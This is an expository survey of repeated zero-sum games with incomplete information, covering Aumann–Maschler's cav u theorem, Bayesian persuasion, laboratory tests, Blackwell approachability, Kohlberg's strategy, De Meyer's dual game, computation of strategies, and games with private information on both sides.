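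Concavification has had its widest use in *Bayesian persuasion*, a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011 and that Castellon Koltun and colleagues place among the work Aumann and Maschler influenced. A sender chooses how to investigate a question and must report the result, and a receiver then takes one action. In the standard example, a judge thinks a defendant guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts only if that probability reaches at least 0.5, while the prosecutor always wants a conviction. With no evidence the judge always acquits, and with full evidence the judge convicts 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that splits the belief of 0.3 into 0, with weight 0.4, and 0.5, with weight 0.6. The judge then convicts 60 per cent of the time, despite reasoning correctly. The calculation is the same as in the repeated game, with the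 prosecutor's chance of a conviction at each belief in place of u. However, the prosecutor must commit in advance to the investigation and to reporting its outcome, since otherwise the prosecutor would gain by reporting guilt every time. Player 1 in the repeated game needs no such commitment, because the guarantee of cav u(p) holds whatever player 2 believes.

### Laboratory tests

Playing optimally is unnatural because informed players must act as if they did not know which row pays more. Nick Feltovich had people play the corner game for two rounds in experiments around 2000, and found that informed players used their information too much and earned less than the theory predicts. This raised the possibility of a "curse of knowledge", in which people are worse off for knowing something because they cannot ignore it.

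Jacquemet and Koessler tested this in June 2007 at the University of Strasbourg with 158 subjects. They used the corner game with its payoffs multiplied by 10, and the three-column game with its payoffs multiplied by 1.5 and raised by 3, so that nobody would lose money. In the third game, player 1 should reveal everything. In state a, Top pays 6 against Left and 4 against Right, and Bottom pays nothing. In state b, Bottom pays 4 against Left and 6 against Right, and Top pays nothing. A player 1 who reveals the state earns 4 in every later round, compared with 2.5 for one who hides it.

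Each pair of subjects stayed together in fixed roles and played 20 repeated games, four of each length from one round to five. Player 1 knew the state from the start, but player 2 learned it only at the end of each game, when both players saw their payoffs. In another treatment of the corner game, neither player knew the state, which allowed a direct measure of the information's value. Subjects received one euro per point of their average earnings in three randomly chosen games. The table gives player 1's average payoff per round.

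| Number of rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner game, theory | 5.00 | 3.75 | 3.33 | 3.21 | 3.07 |
| Corner game, observed | 4.62 | 3.14 | 3.53 | 3.09 | 2.65 |
| Corner game, nobody informed, observed | 2.19 | 2.50 | 2.85 | 2.47 | 2.10 |
| Three-column game, theory | 6.00 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Three-column game, observed | 5.52 | 5.22 | 4.45 | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Full-disclosure game, theory | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.33 | 4.25 | 4.20 |
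| Full-disclosure game, observed | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.40 | 4.36 | 4.21 |

Informed players in the corner game earned more than players who knew nothing at every game length, so there was no curse of knowledge. Average payoffs also stayed below the value of the one-round game, and none was significantly below cav u. In the full-disclosure game, payoffs fell steadily as the games got longer. In the three-column game, they fell until the third round and then stayed close to the theoretical 4.50. Payoffs in the corner game also trended downward, except for an unusually low payoff in the two-round games, which Feltovich had also found.

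Subjects' strategies matched the theory less closely than their payoffs did. In the full-disclosure game they played the row that fits the state at least 94 per cent of the time in every round. In the corner game they should have played it about half the time until the last round. In the five-round games they played it 58, 71, 74 and 85 per cent of the time in the first four rounds, and 98 per cent in the last. In the two-round games they played it 89 per cent of the time in the first round, against an optimum of 50. Subjects in the uninformed treatment stayed between 43 and 57 per cent. Informed players did hold back more in the opening rounds of long games, where revealing the state loses them more. Informed players in the three-column game came closest to an unfamiliar optimum. In the middle rounds of the longer games they played the fitting row between 66 and 89 per cent of the time,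 around the 75 per cent that the partly revealing strategy prescribes.

Informed players in the corner game gave away much of their information, yet they averaged 2.65 points per round over five rounds, when a player who reveals the state at once should average only 1. They did better because their opponents did not fully exploit what they saw. When player 1 had chosen the fitting row in every earlier round, player 2 earned about 8.5 points out of 10, though drawing the obvious conclusion would have earned 10. When player 1 had played the wrong row every time, player 2 tended to be misled and earned only 3.8, less than the 5 from guessing. Player 1's error of revealing too much and player 2's error of not fully exploiting it partly cancelled out, so payoffs near the theoretical value are weak evidence that either side played as the theory prescribes.

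The size of the experiment also limits what the payoffs can establish. Only 12 pairs played the full-disclosure game and 11 the three-column game. The corner game had 33 pairs, but their payoffs varied so much that a statistical test could easily miss a gap of half a point from the theoretical value. Because the games lasted at most five rounds, the experiment tested cav u only as a lower bound on payoffs in short games. The account published in 2013 is more cautious than the working paper. In it, Jacquemet and Koessler write that the worth of information "does not always coincide with the theoretical prediction", and they base their case on its qualitative properties. According to a summary by their institute, they found that the inability to hide information completely did little harm in the end, because subjects adjusted as the losses from disclosure rose.

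### Opponents who play only once

In Aumann and Maschler's model, player 2 is as patient as player 1. Many informed parties instead face a succession of strangers. A dealer with private information about an asset trades with one investor after another, and a firm that knows its own competence sells to customers who care only about today's purchase. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, replaces player 2 with a sequence of players who each play a single round, see what happened before them and care only about their own payoff. If they observe the rows, player 1's long-run equilibrium payoff is still cav u(p). According to Waizmann, Jean-Pierre Beaud and Sylvain Sorin studied the same question in 2000.

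The proof of the upper bound suggests why the result still holds. In that proof, player 2 plays the best column for the current round at the current belief, as a player with no future rounds would. Patience gives player 2 no advantage, because the choice of column does not affect what player 2 learns.

That changes when what player 2 learns depends on the column. Waizmann adds a third column to the corner game. Player 2 pays 2 in this column whatever the row and state, and it is the only column that reveals player 1's row. A patient player 2 can choose it at random in one round out of a hundred, which adds at most 0.02 to the average payment per round, and will sooner or later detect any use of the information. Player 1 is then back to p(1 − p). A player 2 who plays once never chooses the third column, since only later players would benefit. Player 1 can therefore use the information in every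 round without revealing anything, and earns the smaller of p and 1 − p. At p = 1/2 that is 1/2 instead of 1/4. In general, a patient player 1 does at least as well against short-lived opponents as against a long-lived one, and in many games strictly better. For these games Waizmann replaces the non-revealing strategy with a weaker condition, which requires only that player 1 reveal nothing through the columns that opponents actually play. This describes the equilibrium payoffs only partially, so the case of imperfect observation is not settled.

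### Payoffs other than the average

Castellon Koltun and colleagues study *tail-measurable* payoffs, which depend on the whole infinite play but stay the same if finitely many rounds change. For example, an investor may care about the size of fluctuations as well as the average return, or a research programme may succeed only if breakthroughs come often enough. The long-run average is also tail-measurable, but a discounted sum is not, because the first rounds always affect it.

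For every tail-measurable payoff, the most player 1 can guarantee is still cav u(p), where u is now the value of the game in which neither player knows the state. A single disclosure at the start is enough. Spreading it out gains player 1 nothing, because player 2 could wait until player 1 had finished revealing information and only then play seriously, without losing anything. To prove that player 1 can do no better, Castellon Koltun and colleagues adapt the argument from the average-payoff case. Player 2 picks a strategy that is nearly optimal at the current belief and keeps to it until the belief has moved appreciably, then picks a new one. Because beliefs converge, player 2 almost surely switches only finitely often, and the rounds before the last switch do not affect the payoff.

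This response, however, requires player 2 to know player 1's strategy. Tracking payoffs, which removes that requirement under the average payoff, is impossible when there are no payoffs per round, and the value may then fail to exist. In the example that Castellon Koltun and colleagues give, the players take turns to choose ℓ or r, and two states are equally likely. Player 1's payoff is as follows:

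| What happens in the long run | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 plays ℓ infinitely often | −1 | 2 |
| Player 2 plays ℓ finitely often, player 1 infinitely often | −2 | 1 |
| Both play ℓ only finitely often | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 can guarantee 1/4 by splitting the belief in state 1 from 1/2 into 0, with weight 1/4, and 2/3, with weight 3/4. The function u is 1 at belief 0 and 0 at belief 2/3.

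But no strategy of player 2 can hold player 1 below 1/2. Suppose player 1 knows player 2's strategy and plays r in both states until it is nearly certain whether player 2 will go on playing ℓ forever. If so, player 1 keeps playing r, and the payoffs of −1 and 2 average 1/2. If not, player 1 stays with r in state 1, for a payoff of 0, and switches to ℓ in state 2, for a payoff of 1, which again averages 1/2. The switch reveals the state, but player 2 cannot benefit, since returning to ℓ would raise player 1's payoff from 1 to 2. Each player wants to see the other's long-run plan before settling on one. Castellon Koltun and colleagues show that the gap persists if the payoff depends on how often the players choose ℓ, so that occasional deviations do not matter. It is an open question which conditions on the payoff restore the value.

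### Uncertain time preferences

The uniform value applies to players who are patient enough, but it doesn't specify how patient they must be. It gives no direct guidance for moderately patient players whose discount rates are only roughly known. When only player 1 knows the state, the value at a given discount factor can be well above cav u(p), and a strategy tuned to the wrong factor might do badly.

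Neyman treats this problem for *impatient valuations*, which weight the rounds so that the weights add up to one and no round counts for more than an earlier one. Discounting at a fixed rate and averaging over T rounds are both examples. The distance between two valuations is the largest difference in the weight they give to any single round, so discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91 are 0.01 apart. For zero-sum games in which only player 1 knows the state, Neyman states that each player has, for any desired accuracy, a single strategy that is optimal to within that accuracy for all valuations close enough to a given one. He states a similar result for equilibria of non-zero-sum games.

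Neyman gives both results without proof. They do not follow from his theorem for stochastic games, which assumes that the players observe the state, because player 2 does not observe it here. If the results hold, a player in one of these games who misjudged anyone's discount rate by a percentage point would lose little payoff. But a single strategy covers only a small neighbourhood of valuations, so a player who cannot tell whether the other side is impatient or very patient may still have to choose between using the information now and saving it.

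## How the uninformed player limits its losses

Player 2 can hold player 1 to cav u(p) by restarting an optimal T-round strategy every T rounds, but the method is crude. Player 1 can exploit a player 2 who instead updates beliefs and responds to them, even though that approach looks more natural.

### Why updating beliefs is not enough

Suppose that in the corner game player 2 assumes that player 1 follows the 60/40 plan, updates by Bayes' rule after seeing each row, and plays the best column mix for the current belief. When the belief in state a is p, that mix plays Left with probability 1 − p. If the state is b, player 1 can play Top for 100 rounds, earning nothing while player 2 becomes almost certain of state a and shifts to Right. Player 1 then switches to Bottom and earns close to 1 per round until the belief has fallen back to 1/2, a hundred rounds later. Player 1 can repeat this cycle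 forever, and can do the reverse in state a. Player 1's average payoff is about 0.49 per round, nearly twice the value of 1/4.

Player 2 cannot reliably limit its losses by assuming that player 1 plays optimally. An optimal player 1 tosses a coin in every round, so player 2's belief stays at 1/2 and it loses an average of 1/4 per round with either column. Always playing Left is therefore a best response. But if player 2 always plays Left, player 1 can earn 1 per round in state a by playing Top, and averages 1/2 over the two states. *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (Li and Shamma, 2017) therefore bases player 2's algorithm on something other than the belief.

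Player 2 can, however, work out each round's payoff in each state, since both players see the row and the column. In the corner game, player 1's average payoff is the frequency of Top-Left if the state is a, and the frequency of Bottom-Right if the state is b. Player 2 has to keep each frequency at or below 1/4. Limiting their sum to 1/2 is not enough, because player 1 could aim for Top-Left half the time in state a and Bottom-Right half the time in state b.

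No mix of columns achieves this in a single round. If player 2 plays Left with probability y, Top earns y in state a and Bottom earns 1 − y in state b, and these cannot both be at most 1/4. Player 2 can achieve it only on average over many rounds.

### Blackwell's approachability

*An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956) introduced the general problem. The payoff in each round is a vector, here with one number for each state, and a player tries to bring the running average of these vectors into a target set C. The set is *approachable* if, for every ε > 0, the player has a strategy that brings the average's expected distance from C below ε after some fixed number of rounds and keeps it there, whatever the opponent does.

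Blackwell's condition determines whether a closed convex set C is approachable. For each point z outside C, let z′ be the point of C nearest to z. The line through z′ at right angles to the segment from z to z′ (a plane or hyperplane if payoff vectors have more than two entries) has all of C on the far side from z or on the line itself. C is approachable exactly when, for every such z, the player has a mix of actions that puts the expected payoff vector on the far side or on the line, whatever the opponent does.

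An equivalent condition is easier to check: for every mix the opponent might use, the player has a reply whose expected vector lies in C. In the corner game, if player 1 plays Top with probability x, player 2 can reply with Left with probability 1 − x. Top-Left and Bottom-Right then each have probability x(1 − x), which is never more than 1/4. So player 2 can hold both frequencies to 1/4 in the long run without ever knowing x. Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2013), in *A Primal Condition for Approachability with Partial Monitoring*, point out that this second condition does not provide a strategy, whereas the geometric one does:

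1. If the average payoff vector so far lies in C, play anything.
2. If it lies at a point z outside C, play the mix that the geometric condition provides for z.

The proof is short. Let z be the average after t rounds, d its distance from C, and g the payoff vector of the next round. The new average, minus z′, is [t(z − z′) + (g − z′)]/(t + 1). Taking squared lengths and multiplying by (t + 1)² gives

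(t + 1)² × (new distance)² ≤ t²d² + |g − z′|² + 2t (g − z′)·(z − z′).

The last term is at most zero on average, because the expected g lies on the other side of the line from z. The middle term is at most 4M² on average, where M is now the length of the longest possible payoff vector. The expected value of t²d² therefore grows by at most 4M² per round and is at most 4M²T after T rounds. Dividing by T² and taking the square root shows that the expected distance is at most 2M/√T.

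### Kohlberg's strategy

Kohlberg (1975), in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information*, constructed an optimal strategy for player 2 from this result.

1. Draw the tangent to cav u at the prior p. With two states, this is a straight line that touches cav u at p and nowhere falls below it.
2. Read off the height of the line at the belief that is certain of each state. These heights are the ceilings.
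3. Follow Blackwell's rule, with the target set consisting of all payoff vectors that have no entry above its ceiling.

The ceilings are numbers l(k) whose average under the prior p equals cav u(p) and whose average under any other belief q is at least cav u(q).

The target set satisfies Blackwell's condition. If some entries are too high, the nearest point of the set is the one with those entries lowered to their ceilings. Dividing the excesses by their sum gives a vector q, which has the form of a belief but comes from payoffs, not from evidence about the state. Player 2 plays the best column mix in the average game at q. This keeps the q-weighted average of the expected payoffs at or below u(q). Since u(q) is at most cav u(q), and cav u(q) is at most the q-weighted average of the ceilings, the expected vector is on the side of the line that Blackwell's condition requires.

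In each state k, player 1's expected average payoff over T rounds is thus at most l(k) + 2M/√T. Averaged over the prior, this payoff is at most cav u(p) + 2M/√T. A single strategy gives this guarantee for every T, however player 1 plays.

In the corner game at a prior of 1/2, the curve p(1 − p) peaks, so its tangent is flat and both ceilings are 1/4. Player 2 should play Left with a probability equal to Bottom-Right's share of the total excess over the ceilings. If Top-Left has come up 30 times and Bottom-Right 27 times after 100 rounds, the excesses are 0.05 and 0.02, so player 2 plays Left with probability 2/7 and Right with probability 5/7. If only Top-Left is above its ceiling, player 2 plays Right for certain. Since M is 1 here, the expected overshoot is at most 0.2 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000. In the long run, this strategy holds the bluffer who earned 0.49 against the belief-updater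 to 1/4.

This protection can allow larger losses than necessary. If player 1 naively plays Top forever in state a, a player 2 who correctly inferred the state would lose nothing, while the ceiling only guarantees a loss of at most 1/4. But Blackwell's rule lets player 2 play anything while both frequencies are at or below their ceilings, so player 2 can use those rounds to act on a guess. After a long run of Tops, player 2 can play Right. If the guess is correct, player 1 gets almost nothing, and if player 1 is bluffing, it still cannot push either frequency above 1/4 for long.

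The prior affects only the choice of ceilings. If player 2 thinks state a has probability 0.8, the tangent gives ceilings of 0.04 in state a and 0.64 in state b, which average to cav u(0.8) = 0.16. If the states are in fact equally likely, the ceilings still hold, but player 1's expected payoff can be as high as 0.34.

In the three-column game at a prior of 1/2, both ceilings are 1. Player 2 plays Middle if state a accounts for more than three quarters of the total excess, Left if state b does, and Right otherwise. At a prior of 0.1, the ceilings are 4 and 0, and player 2 can meet them by always playing Left.

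The method also works when player 2 sees only random signals of player 1's rows. In Mannor and colleagues' reconstruction of Kohlberg's argument, player 2 records the highest payoff in each state that is consistent with the signals, and keeps these worst cases below the ceilings. To learn how often each signal occurs, player 2 plays in long blocks and occasionally tries every column, which slows convergence. The argument requires the worst cases for all the states to be possible at once, and they are, because player 1 can use a different mix of rows in each state as long as the mixes produce the same signals.

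In other games with vector payoffs, the worst cases for different entries may not be able to occur together. Mannor and colleagues give an example in which a player who sees the opponent's actions can keep both entries at or below zero, while a player who sees nothing cannot. Perchet's *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) gives the exact condition for such games, but its strategy takes more and more computation per round as play goes on. For target sets with flat sides, the 2013 work replaced this strategy with a more efficient one that uses projections, as Blackwell's original did.

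### Learning without a prior

Approachability also solves a problem with no prior. In every round, a decision-maker and the environment each choose an action, and the decision-maker knows nothing about how the environment chooses. The *regret* for each of the decision-maker's actions is the average payoff that action would have earned if played in every round, minus the average payoff actually earned. In Renault's example, someone guesses every day whether it will rain. If it rains every day, someone who is right on 90 per cent of days still does worse than if they had always guessed rain.

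The regrets form a vector with one entry per action, and the player wants no entry to be above zero. A rule that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000 plays each action with a probability proportional to its regret, ignoring negative regrets. Suppose that over ten days it rained six times and the guesser was right three times. Always guessing rain would have given three more correct guesses, and always guessing dry one more. On the eleventh day, the guesser therefore says rain with probability 3/4. The rule satisfies Blackwell's condition whatever the weather, so the expected regret shrinks like 1/√T.

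Renault proves a stronger version, in which the decision-maker does not regret failing to make any particular substitution, such as saying "dry" on the days when they said "rain". The vector now has an entry for every pair of actions. The easier of the two conditions for approachability holds because the decision-maker can play a best reply to any known mix, and then no substitution would help.

The guarantee holds for every sequence of events, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the decision-maker's strategy but not its future random draws. In a zero-sum game, the decision-maker therefore earns at least the value in the long run, because some fixed action always earns at least the value against the opponent's observed frequencies. If the opponent plays badly, the decision-maker earns more.

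However, the benchmark is what a fixed action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, and an opponent who reacts might have moved differently. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0 to 3, suppose the opponent copies the player's previous move. A player who always defects earns 1 per round and has no regret, since cooperating against a defector would have earned 0, but always cooperating would have earned 2. The decision-maker must also know what each action would have earned. Player 2 in Aumann and Maschler's model does not know this, and so needs a separate account for each state.

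Earlier researchers showed that an algorithm for approachability can be converted into one for minimizing regret, and vice versa. The same is true of *calibration*, which requires, for example, that it rain on 70 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast, although those conversions can be inefficient. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to gradient equilibrium, a criterion from 2025 under which the average slope of the losses must shrink to zero. One result is a family of regret-minimizing algorithms that do not require the number of rounds or the size of the payoffs in advance. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) modifies Blackwell's procedure, which separates the average from the target set with the line through the nearest point. The new algorithm omits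 this step and requires only a way to compute best responses.

### The dual game

Kohlberg's strategy is optimal in the long run, but in a short game, or for an impatient player, an error of 2M/√T is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Player 1 can use the recursion for the value of a T-round game to choose what to do at each belief, but player 2 needs one based on something player 2 can observe. Bernard De Meyer provided one in *Repeated Games, Duality and the Central Limit Theorem* (1996) by introducing the *dual game*.

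In the dual game, player 1 chooses the state, which a lottery decides in the original game, and pays a fee that depends on that state. Player 2 knows the fees but not the choice. If the fee for each state equals the most that player 1 could earn in that state against player 2's optimal strategy in the original game, player 1 can at best break even. Li and Shamma show that, with these fees, an optimal strategy for player 2 in the dual game is also optimal in the original one. After each round, player 2 subtracts from every fee player 1's payoff from that round in that state, averaged over player 2's own random choice of column, and needs to remember only the updated fees.

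For example, in the two-round corner game with a prior of 1/2, the value is 3/8 per round, or 3/4 in total, and the fee is 3/4 in both states. Player 2 tosses a coin to choose a column in the first round. If player 1 plays Top, it earns an expected 1/2 in state a and nothing in state b, so the remaining fees are 1/4 and 3/4. In the second round, player 2 plays Left with probability 1/4. Player 1 can then earn 1/4 with Top in state a or 3/4 with Bottom in state b, which breaks even in both states. Player 2 could not have found this mix by tracking beliefs, because an optimal player 1 reveals nothing in the first round and the belief stays at 1/2, where both columns look equally good.

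De Meyer used the dual game to explain why the normal curve appears in the values of long games. He and Dinah Rosenberg later gave a new proof of the cav u theorem in *"Cav u" and the Dual Game* (1999). Their proof uses Fenchel duality, which describes a function by its tangents. Replacing u by its tangents from above and rebuilding a function from them gives cav u, which is why the ceilings on the uninformed player's losses come from a tangent.

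### Computing the strategies

Aumann and Maschler's theorem gives the value but no procedure for calculating it. *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) gave the first algorithms. With K states, player 1 must choose up to K + 1 beliefs and their weights to maximize the weighted average of u. For any single belief, u is easy to compute by *linear programming*, a standard method for maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. But the beliefs and weights are both unknown, and they are multiplied together in the constraint that the beliefs average to the prior. This makes the problem non-convex, so a method that improves a solution step by step can get stuck at one that is not the best. It may also be impossible to compute an exact solution, since in some games the only optimal strategy uses irrational probabilities.

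Gilpin and Sandholm therefore use an approximation. They lay a grid over the possible beliefs, compute u at every grid point and use one more linear program to find the best weights. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a grid spacing of 0.01, two states require 101 grid points, five states about 4.6 million and ten states more than 4 trillion. The method scales well with the number of actions but badly with the number of states. Player 2 then follows Kohlberg's strategy, solving one small linear program per round. Gilpin and Sandholm report no numerical experiments, and their examples are the safe-row, corner and three-column games, each with two states.

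For games of fixed length, Li and Shamma found a linear program whose size grows only in proportion to the number of states. It relies partly on the fact that neither player needs to remember player 2's past columns. The program still grows exponentially with the number of rounds, because it needs separate variables for every possible sequence of rows. With two rows, there are more than a billion sequences of 30 rounds.

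In a small test case, a network can send data through one of two channels, with capacities of 3 and 1, and only the network knows which is which. In each round, an attacker either blocks a channel, at a cost of 1, or only watches. With three rounds, the network's linear program had 35 variables and 65 constraints, and the attacker's had 23 and 44. The game was worth 6.57 to the network, or 2.19 per round, compared with 2 per round if it ignored its information. The network should use the better channel about 64 per cent of the time in the first round. An attacker that sees the same channel used twice should block it with probability 0.68 in the third round. The network's average total in 5,000 simulated plays was 6.58.

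If the game has no fixed end and the players discount the future, Li and Shamma have the uninformed player solve the next N rounds, play the first move and then solve again. The loss is at most 2δᴺ⁺¹/(1 − δ) times the highest value the game has at any prior. In their example, with a discount factor of 0.3, looking four rounds ahead brings the bound below 1 per cent. At a discount factor of 0.99, the same accuracy would require looking almost a thousand rounds ahead, far more than a linear program of this kind can handle. For very patient players, Kohlberg's strategy takes much less computation.

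More recent work deals with *differential games*, in which the players move continuously, as in a pursuit. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2025) describes its method as the first practical way to solve such games with a continuous range of actions without first simplifying each problem by hand. According to *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026), with I possible states, the informed player never needs to randomize over more than I actions at any point, and the uninformed player never needs more than I + 1. An algorithm can therefore search for a few good actions instead of a probability for every possible one, which makes games as large as football manageable.

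## Private information on both sides

In the Geneva talks, both sides had private information, but the results so far assume that only player 1 does. Aumann and Maschler therefore also studied a zero-sum game in which the state has two parts, k and l. A lottery draws k with probabilities p and, independently, l with probabilities q. Player 1 learns only k and player 2 learns only l. Each pair (k, l) has its own payoff table, and the rounds proceed as before.

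Player 2's belief about k now starts at p and can change only through player 1's rows, while player 1's belief about l starts at q and can change only through player 2's columns. Both beliefs are martingales, and the splitting lemma applies to each player. If neither player uses any private information, they play the average of all the tables, weighted by p and q. The value of this average game is u(p, q).

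### The order of disclosure

For fixed q, cav_I u is the concavification of u as a function of p. It is the most player 1 can earn by splitting player 2's belief. Player 2 wants the payoff to be low, so the matching operation for player 2 is convexification. For fixed p, vex_II u is the largest convex function of q that lies on or below u. It is the lowest average payoff player 2 can reach by splitting player 1's belief.

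Both players can disclose information, so both operations apply, and their order matters. In cav_I vex_II u, player 1 discloses first and player 2 chooses the best disclosure in reply. In vex_II cav_I u, player 2 discloses first. The first quantity is never larger than the second, because whoever discloses last can adapt to what the other has revealed.

Aumann, Maschler and Stearns proved that in the infinitely repeated game, the most player 1 can guarantee, the *maxmin*, is cav_I vex_II u(p, q). The lowest payoff to which player 2 can be sure of holding player 1, the *minmax*, is vex_II cav_I u(p, q). The game has a uniform value exactly when the two are equal.

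Player 1's guarantee follows from the one-sided theorem. Player 1 splits player 2's belief once at the start and ignores k from then on. In the rest of the game only player 2 uses private information, so player 1 can adopt Kohlberg's strategy for the uninformed player and lose no more than the bound in that theorem.

To see why player 1 can't guarantee more, suppose player 2 knows player 1's strategy. For this part of the proof, Renault describes the *informational content* of the strategy, which is the largest expected sum of squared changes in player 2's belief that player 2's play can produce. The cap on learning makes it finite. Player 2 first plays a sequence of columns that nearly reaches this maximum. The sequence need not depend on l, so it reveals nothing about l. By the end of this phase, player 2 has learned almost everything that player 1 will ever reveal, and only then starts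 to use l. The opening phase may be long, but it doesn't affect the average payoff of an infinitely repeated game.

In *Minmax and maxmin of repeated games with incomplete information* (1980), Mertens and Zamir extended the theorem to a wider family of games that Mertens had studied earlier. The theorem also holds when k and l are correlated, provided that the two operations use only beliefs a player can induce.

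### A game without a uniform value

Mertens and Zamir's 1971 example, which Renault's survey reproduces, shows how far apart the two guarantees can be. Player 1 knows whether the first part of the state is a or b, and player 2 knows whether the second part is c or d. The entries are payoffs to player 1.

| State | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | Top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
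| a, c | Bottom | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| a, d | Top | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| a, d | Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b, c | Top | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| b, c | Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b, d | Top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b, d | Bottom | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Every state has a row of zeros, so player 1 could always avoid a loss by playing that row if they knew both parts of the state. But player 1 can't identify the row from a or b alone.

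Let p be the probability of a and q the probability of c. In the average table, Top pays p − q in columns 1 and 3 and the negative of that in columns 2 and 4. Bottom pays p + q − 1 in columns 2 and 3 and the negative of that in columns 1 and 4. The four columns cover every combination of signs, so player 2 always has a column in which neither row pays more than 0. Player 1 can do no better than choose the row with the smaller loss, and so

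u(p, q) = −min(|p − q|, |p + q − 1|).

Take even odds on both sides. If player 1 has to disclose first, the possibilities include:

| Player 1 discloses | Player 2's belief in a | Player 2's best reply | Payoff to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | Reveal everything | −1/2 |
| Everything | 0 or 1 | Reveal nothing | −1/2 |
| Part | 1/4 or 3/4 | Either | −1/4 |

The partial disclosure is best, so the maxmin is −1/4. If player 2 instead discloses first and moves player 1's belief in c to some q, player 1 replies by splitting player 2's belief in a from 1/2 into q and 1 − q, with equal weights. At both beliefs u is 0. Player 1 can do this for every q, so the minmax is 0.

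Each player therefore gains 1/4 per round if the other discloses first. Player 1 can't secure this gain by revealing nothing until player 2 does, because player 2 can fake a disclosure. Suppose player 1 plans to treat a long run of column 1 as proof of c and then play the safe row for c, which is Top in state a and Bottom in state b. If player 2 knows this, they will play column 1 many times whether the truth is c or d. Player 1's next rows then reveal whether the state is a or b. If the truth is d, player 2 now knows the state and can win 1 in every later round. If it is c, nobody wins anything. The plan earns player 1 an average of −1/2, which is worse than disclosing part of the information at the start. Player 2 can't wait safely either, because against any fixed strategy of player 2, player 1 can draw out the information first and earn about 0.

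### Why long finite games still have a limit

With a known number of rounds T the game always has a value, v_T(p, q). Mertens and Zamir proved that these values converge as T grows, even where no uniform value exists. The limit v is the only continuous function that satisfies both of these equations:

v = cav_I min(u, v)

v = vex_II max(u, v)

Read together, they determine who should disclose at each pair of beliefs:

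- Where u is below v, playing on without disclosure would give player 1 less than the game is worth. Player 1 should split player 2's belief into points where u is at least v.
- Where u is above v, player 2 is the one who would do badly, and should split player 1's belief into points where u is at most v.
- Where u equals v, neither player needs to disclose anything.

Gensbittel and Renault (2018), in *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides*, sketch how the proof turns this rule into a strategy. (Their own theorem extends the result to private states that change over time.) In a game of fixed length, player 1 can reason as if player 2's strategy were known. Player 1 can then compute both beliefs after every round and proceed as follows:

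1. If u is at least v at the current beliefs, play the best row mix of the average game and disclose nothing.
2. If u is below v, first split player 2's belief as the rule prescribes. The first equation ensures that a suitable split exists and that the average of v over the new beliefs is no lower than before.
3. When player 2 discloses something, player 1's belief moves. Because v is convex in q, this can't lower v on average.

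Player 1 would then earn at least v(p, q) per round on average if player 2 never used l in the current round. As in the proof of the cav u theorem, player 2's use of l lowers player 1's payoff, but the cap on learning limits this loss to order 1/√T on average. The same argument with the roles exchanged bounds the value from above.

The error in v_T is thus of order 1/√T, or 1/T^(1/3) if the players see only state-independent signals of each other's actions. Both rates are the same as with private information on one side.

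For the game above, the solution at even odds is −1/8, halfway between the two guarantees. Since u is 0 there and v is lower, player 2 should disclose information that moves player 1's belief in c from 1/2 to 3/8 or 5/8. At either belief u is −1/8, and both players can stop disclosing. Player 1 gains nothing by disclosing in response. If player 1's belief in c is 3/8, for example, player 1 can bring u back to 0 by moving player 2's belief in a to 3/8 or 5/8. But player 2 can then disclose again, splitting player 1's belief of 3/8 into 1/4 and 1/2, and u returns to −1/8 in every case.

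The infinitely repeated game has no uniform value because this reasoning depends on knowing the other player's strategy. Without a fixed T, a player must choose one strategy for all long games, and the opponent can outwait that player.

This matters to anyone unsure of the horizon or of how patient the players are. Neyman shows that, in stochastic games, strategies that remain nearly optimal when time preferences shift slightly exist only if there is a uniform value. In the example, averaging over 10,000 rounds and averaging over any larger number give each round weights that differ by at most 1/10,000, so these preferences are almost identical by Neyman's measure. Yet player 1 can earn about −1/8 at each of these lengths with a strategy chosen for that length, while no single strategy guarantees more than about −1/4 at all of them.

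### Finding the strategies

Even when the game has a fixed length, computing optimal play is harder than in the one-sided game. The recursion for v_T now needs beliefs about both players' private information, and each belief depends on the strategy of the player who holds that information. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton (2014) point out in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information: the dependent case* that neither player can therefore use the recursion directly.

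De Meyer and Marino solved the problem in 2005 for independent k and l by extending the dual game to private information on both sides. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton's version also handles correlated k and l. To their surprise, it required a variable that the independent case does not need, for the weight of the remaining game.

The limit v can also be hard to describe. According to Gensbittel and Renault, some of Mertens and Zamir's examples suggest that v may not be *semi-algebraic*, meaning describable by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. In the game above, v does have a formula. When p is 1/2, v equals −q(1 − 2q) for q up to 1/4, stays at −1/8 until q reaches 3/4, and then rises symmetrically to 0 at q = 1.

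### One and a half sides

A player who knows the payoff table may still be unsure what the other player believes about it. Sorin and Zamir (1985), in *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides*, showed that a game with this uncertainty may have no uniform value. In their model, a lottery first chooses one of two priors, and only player 2 learns which. The true table is then drawn from that prior and shown only to player 1, who doesn't know how likely player 2 thinks that table is.

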